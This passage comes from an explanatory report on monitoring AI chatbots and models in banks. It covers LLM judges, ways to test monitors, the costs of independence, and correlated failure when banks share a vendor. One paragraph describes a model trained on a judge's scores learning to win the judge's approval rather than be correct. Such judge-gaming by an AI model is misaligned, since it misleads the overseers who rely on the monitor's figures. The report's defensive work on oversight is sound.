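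The chain can also end in a simple test. An engineer can read the whole rule that rejects refunds above €15, try it with €15.00 and €15.01, and be confident that it works. However, the rule catches only a failure that someone expected.

For everything else, the chain has to end with people. The FSB's draft says that financial institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even when machines do most of the active monitoring. Accountability gives an executive a reason to look for errors but doesn't reveal them. If a judge misses 60% of errors and the monthly report uses only the judge's figures, the report will show far too few errors, and the accountable executive will have no reason to doubt it.

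The regress argument is therefore weak for refund limits, where a rule determines the right answer, and for most fraud, where an investigator can often find it. The argument is stronger for a chatbot that explains pension choices, because no simple rule defines a good explanation, the result of a choice may take decades to appear, and experts may disagree about which explanations are good. A test can then measure only how often the monitor agrees with the experts the bank chose.

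### Is checking easier than doing?

If checking an answer is easier than producing it, a monitor can be reliable without being as capable as the base model. Checking is clearly easier for some tasks. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Working out which of a customer's fees qualify for a refund takes some skill, but checking that three fees of €15 add up to €45 takes very little.

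*Hard2Verify* (2025) supports the idea with evidence from mathematical proofs and solutions. Three leading models graded each step of their own work, and human experts graded the same steps. The models graded steps correctly more often than they had written them correctly. They therefore did better than if they had approved every step, which would only have matched their rate of writing correct steps.

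Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than deciding whether someone else's is correct. For example, a chatbot can easily write a sensible reason for holding some savings in cash, but a judge has to check every claim in a detailed investment recommendation and notice what is missing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at checking facts than at producing them only within a certain range of exposure to those facts during training. A bank's own refund policy may not be in the training data, in which case both the chatbot and the judge have to look it up.

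Nor is checking much easier for credit decisions, since without outcomes it generally takes a better model of who defaults.

In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested 15 models as both solvers and checkers on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Checkers recognised correct answers more readily when the questions were easy, but their ability to catch wrong answers depended mainly on the solver, and errors by strong models were harder to detect than errors by weak ones. Stronger checkers usually did better, but sometimes they were little better than weak ones, especially when the solver was strong. Because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the overall pattern matters more than the exact scores.

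A bank should choose a chatbot and its monitor as a pair. When GPT-4o filtered out answers it judged wrong, the performance gap between a smaller and a larger version of Google's Gemma 2 shrank by about three quarters. Suppose a bank's weaker chatbot errs in 8% of replies and the monitor catches 80% of those errors, so 1.6% of replies are wrong when they reach customers. A better chatbot errs in only 5%, but its errors are subtler and the monitor catches 60% of them, so 2% are wrong. The weaker chatbot is safer after monitoring, although the bank has to handle more blocked replies.

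A model trained on a judge's scores can also learn to produce answers that the judge approves rather than answers that are correct. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied this kind of training when the judge has no reference answer. Where checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one, neither a bigger judge nor a more varied set of judges made the grading trustworthy again. The paper recommends that the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it is grading. In the overdraft case, the judge would read the account record and the policy, work out that the customer should get €15, and only then open the draft that promises €45.

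This takes one more LLM call and suits questions with definite answers. It fails if the judge independently makes the same mistake as the chatbot, for example because the policy is ambiguous and both models interpret it the same way. A bank that uses a judge's verdicts to improve its chatbot should reserve a different judge or human graders for the final test.

### How to test a monitor

Planting faults is the most direct way to test a monitor, since the bank knows exactly how many there are, but choosing the faults is difficult. *VerifiQuant* (2026), which describes a system that checks financial calculations, planted traps based on the system's own rules. The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could ask whether such a test merely repeats those rules, so it includes a second test built from other questions. Experts who had no access to the system decided whether each of these questions deserved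 an answer, a request for missing information, a request for clarification or a refusal.

A bank should likewise have someone outside the monitoring team plant the faults. These should include errors that the bank's own chatbot has made, including some that the monitor missed, because invented errors can't reveal blind spots that the monitor shares with the chatbot. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of errors that employees wrote and 60% of errors that the chatbot made. The chatbot's errors might simply be harder to spot, so the bank can test another vendor's monitor on them. If that monitor misses only 15%, the original monitor probably shares the chatbot's blind spots.

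**Replaying past failures** can test monitors of credit and fraud models as well as chatbots. The bank runs the monitor on old data in the original order, giving it only what was available on each date, and records when it would have raised an alarm. If staff noticed a broken income feed on 20 March and the monitor would have flagged it on 4 March, the bank would have known about the fault 16 days sooner.

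A bank can't use the same past failures to both build and test the monitor, and it may have few of them. Suppose it has records of 12 failures, uses eight to tune the thresholds and keeps four for the test. A monitor that detects only 47% of failures would still catch all four about one time in 20, so a perfect score is limited evidence that the monitor is reliable.

**Hidden samples graded by people** measure the errors that the monitor misses in live use. They work like the random checks described earlier, except that the experts don't see the monitor's verdicts. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, validated its LLM judge with blinded human ratings and kept the judge unchanged. Payzun and colleagues recommend calibrating judges for high-risk uses against human-rated examples, with periodic checks by experts.

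The samples don't have to be large. In the opening example, 300 passed replies would contain one or two errors on average with the good monitor, and about nine with the bad one. If the bank investigates whenever the experts find five or more, it will mistake one monitor for the other only about one time in 20. At five minutes per reply, checking 300 replies takes 25 hours a month. Even if the experts find no errors in 300 replies, though, the true error rate could be as high as 1%, or about 500 wrong replies a month.

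Using more judges doesn't make up for having few cases. In one experiment by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges voted on sets of 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% when each pair was correctly counted once. A bank that treats votes as independent when comparing two chatbots could pay for an upgrade because of a difference that may be due to chance.

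### What independence costs

Before testing a monitor, a bank can separate it from the base model to make shared errors less likely. Each kind of separation still leaves some risks.

| What the bank separates | What this can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A team overlooks its own mistaken assumption | Both teams rely on the same faulty data |
| Data | One outdated document or broken feed misleads both systems | Both models draw the same wrong conclusion from correct data |
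| Vendor | One update or outage affects both systems | Different vendors' models make the same errors |
| Method | Both systems have the same technical weakness | The alternative method is less accurate |

The FSB's draft recommends giving responsibility for monitoring to staff who did not design or develop the system. It also says that comparing one model with another is most helpful when the two use different data or methods. Certavixx Technologies goes further and wants the monitoring layer to have separate accountability and no shared incentives. For example, the person who runs the judge shouldn't receive a bonus for launching the chatbot on time.

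An independent monitor may not have access to the internal signals that gave whitebox metamodels their advantage, and a separate team knows less about why the model works as it does. A monitor from another company can also be harder to connect to the model. GFMA (2026) told the FSB that AI providers often have their own guardrails, logs and control interfaces, which don't carry over to other providers' systems. Buying the monitor from the chatbot's supplier is therefore easiest, but it is also the choice most likely to result in the monitor and the chatbot making the same errors.

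A second, independent monitor can be worth its false alarms. Suppose the bank's judge misses 60% of the chatbot's 2,500 errors and wrongly stops 2% of the 47,500 correct replies. A weaker monitor from elsewhere misses 40% of errors and wrongly stops 5% of correct replies. If their mistakes are unrelated and the bank stops any reply that either one flags, the results are:

| | Original judge only | Both monitors |
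|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 1,500 | 600 |
| Correct replies stopped | 950 | about 3,280 |
| Cost of needless stops at €3 each | €2,850 | about €9,830 |

The weaker monitor prevents 900 errors for about €7,000, or €8 each, excluding licence fees and staff costs. That is good value if an error means a wrong refund and a complaint, but not if it means a clumsy sentence. If the two monitors mostly miss the same errors, the bank pays for almost as many false alarms but prevents far fewer errors.

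Low-risk internal tools usually don't need full separation. GFMA argues that automated checks can be more sustainable for these tools than manual reviews that add nothing, and that business lines may be able to do their own testing. This seems right for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but it would be a bad arrangement for an agent that pays refunds, because the team that benefits from fast payments would also decide how strictly to check them.

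### When many banks buy the same monitor

Even if each bank's monitor is independent within that bank, many banks can fail together if they use the same one. Suppose 20 banks face a new kind of fraud, and each bank's monitor has a 20% chance of missing it. On average, four banks will miss it whether their monitors are unrelated or shared. But the chance that more than half of the banks miss it is below 0.1% with unrelated monitors and 20% with a shared one, because all 20 banks then miss it together. Criminals who find the gap at one bank can also use it at the others.

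Buying different products reduces this risk less than it seems to, because the products may run on the same LLM or on LLMs with similar errors. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead picked an LLM at random to rank the applicants, around 20% got none. Similar monitors could have a comparable effect on bank customers, for example if every bank's fraud monitor held the same person's payments for review.

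False alarms can spread as well. If a vendor's update makes a shared monitor wrongly report that credit models have become unreliable, many lenders might tighten their lending in the same week. GFMA lists related dangers, including models failing together during market stress and firms acting as a herd because their AI systems make similar decisions.

Banks and supervisors disagree about who should deal with this. In its draft, the FSB asks each institution to record which AI providers it depends on, including those further up the supply chain, and to plan for losing one, perhaps by switching to another provider or doing the work manually. GFMA replies that a single firm may have little bargaining power and no realistic substitute, so authorities should treat reliance on a few providers as a risk to the whole system. GFMA has a point, since a bank can list its own vendors but can't find out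 how many competitors bought the same monitor. Supervisors could collect the lists and see which monitors and underlying LLMs appear most often.

A shared monitor has one advantage. If it misses a fraud at one bank, the vendor can fix the gap for all 20 banks on the same day, while 20 separate teams might each have to suffer the fraud before learning to detect it. This works only if the bank that finds the failure reports it and the vendor tells the others, so banks should write both duties into the contract.
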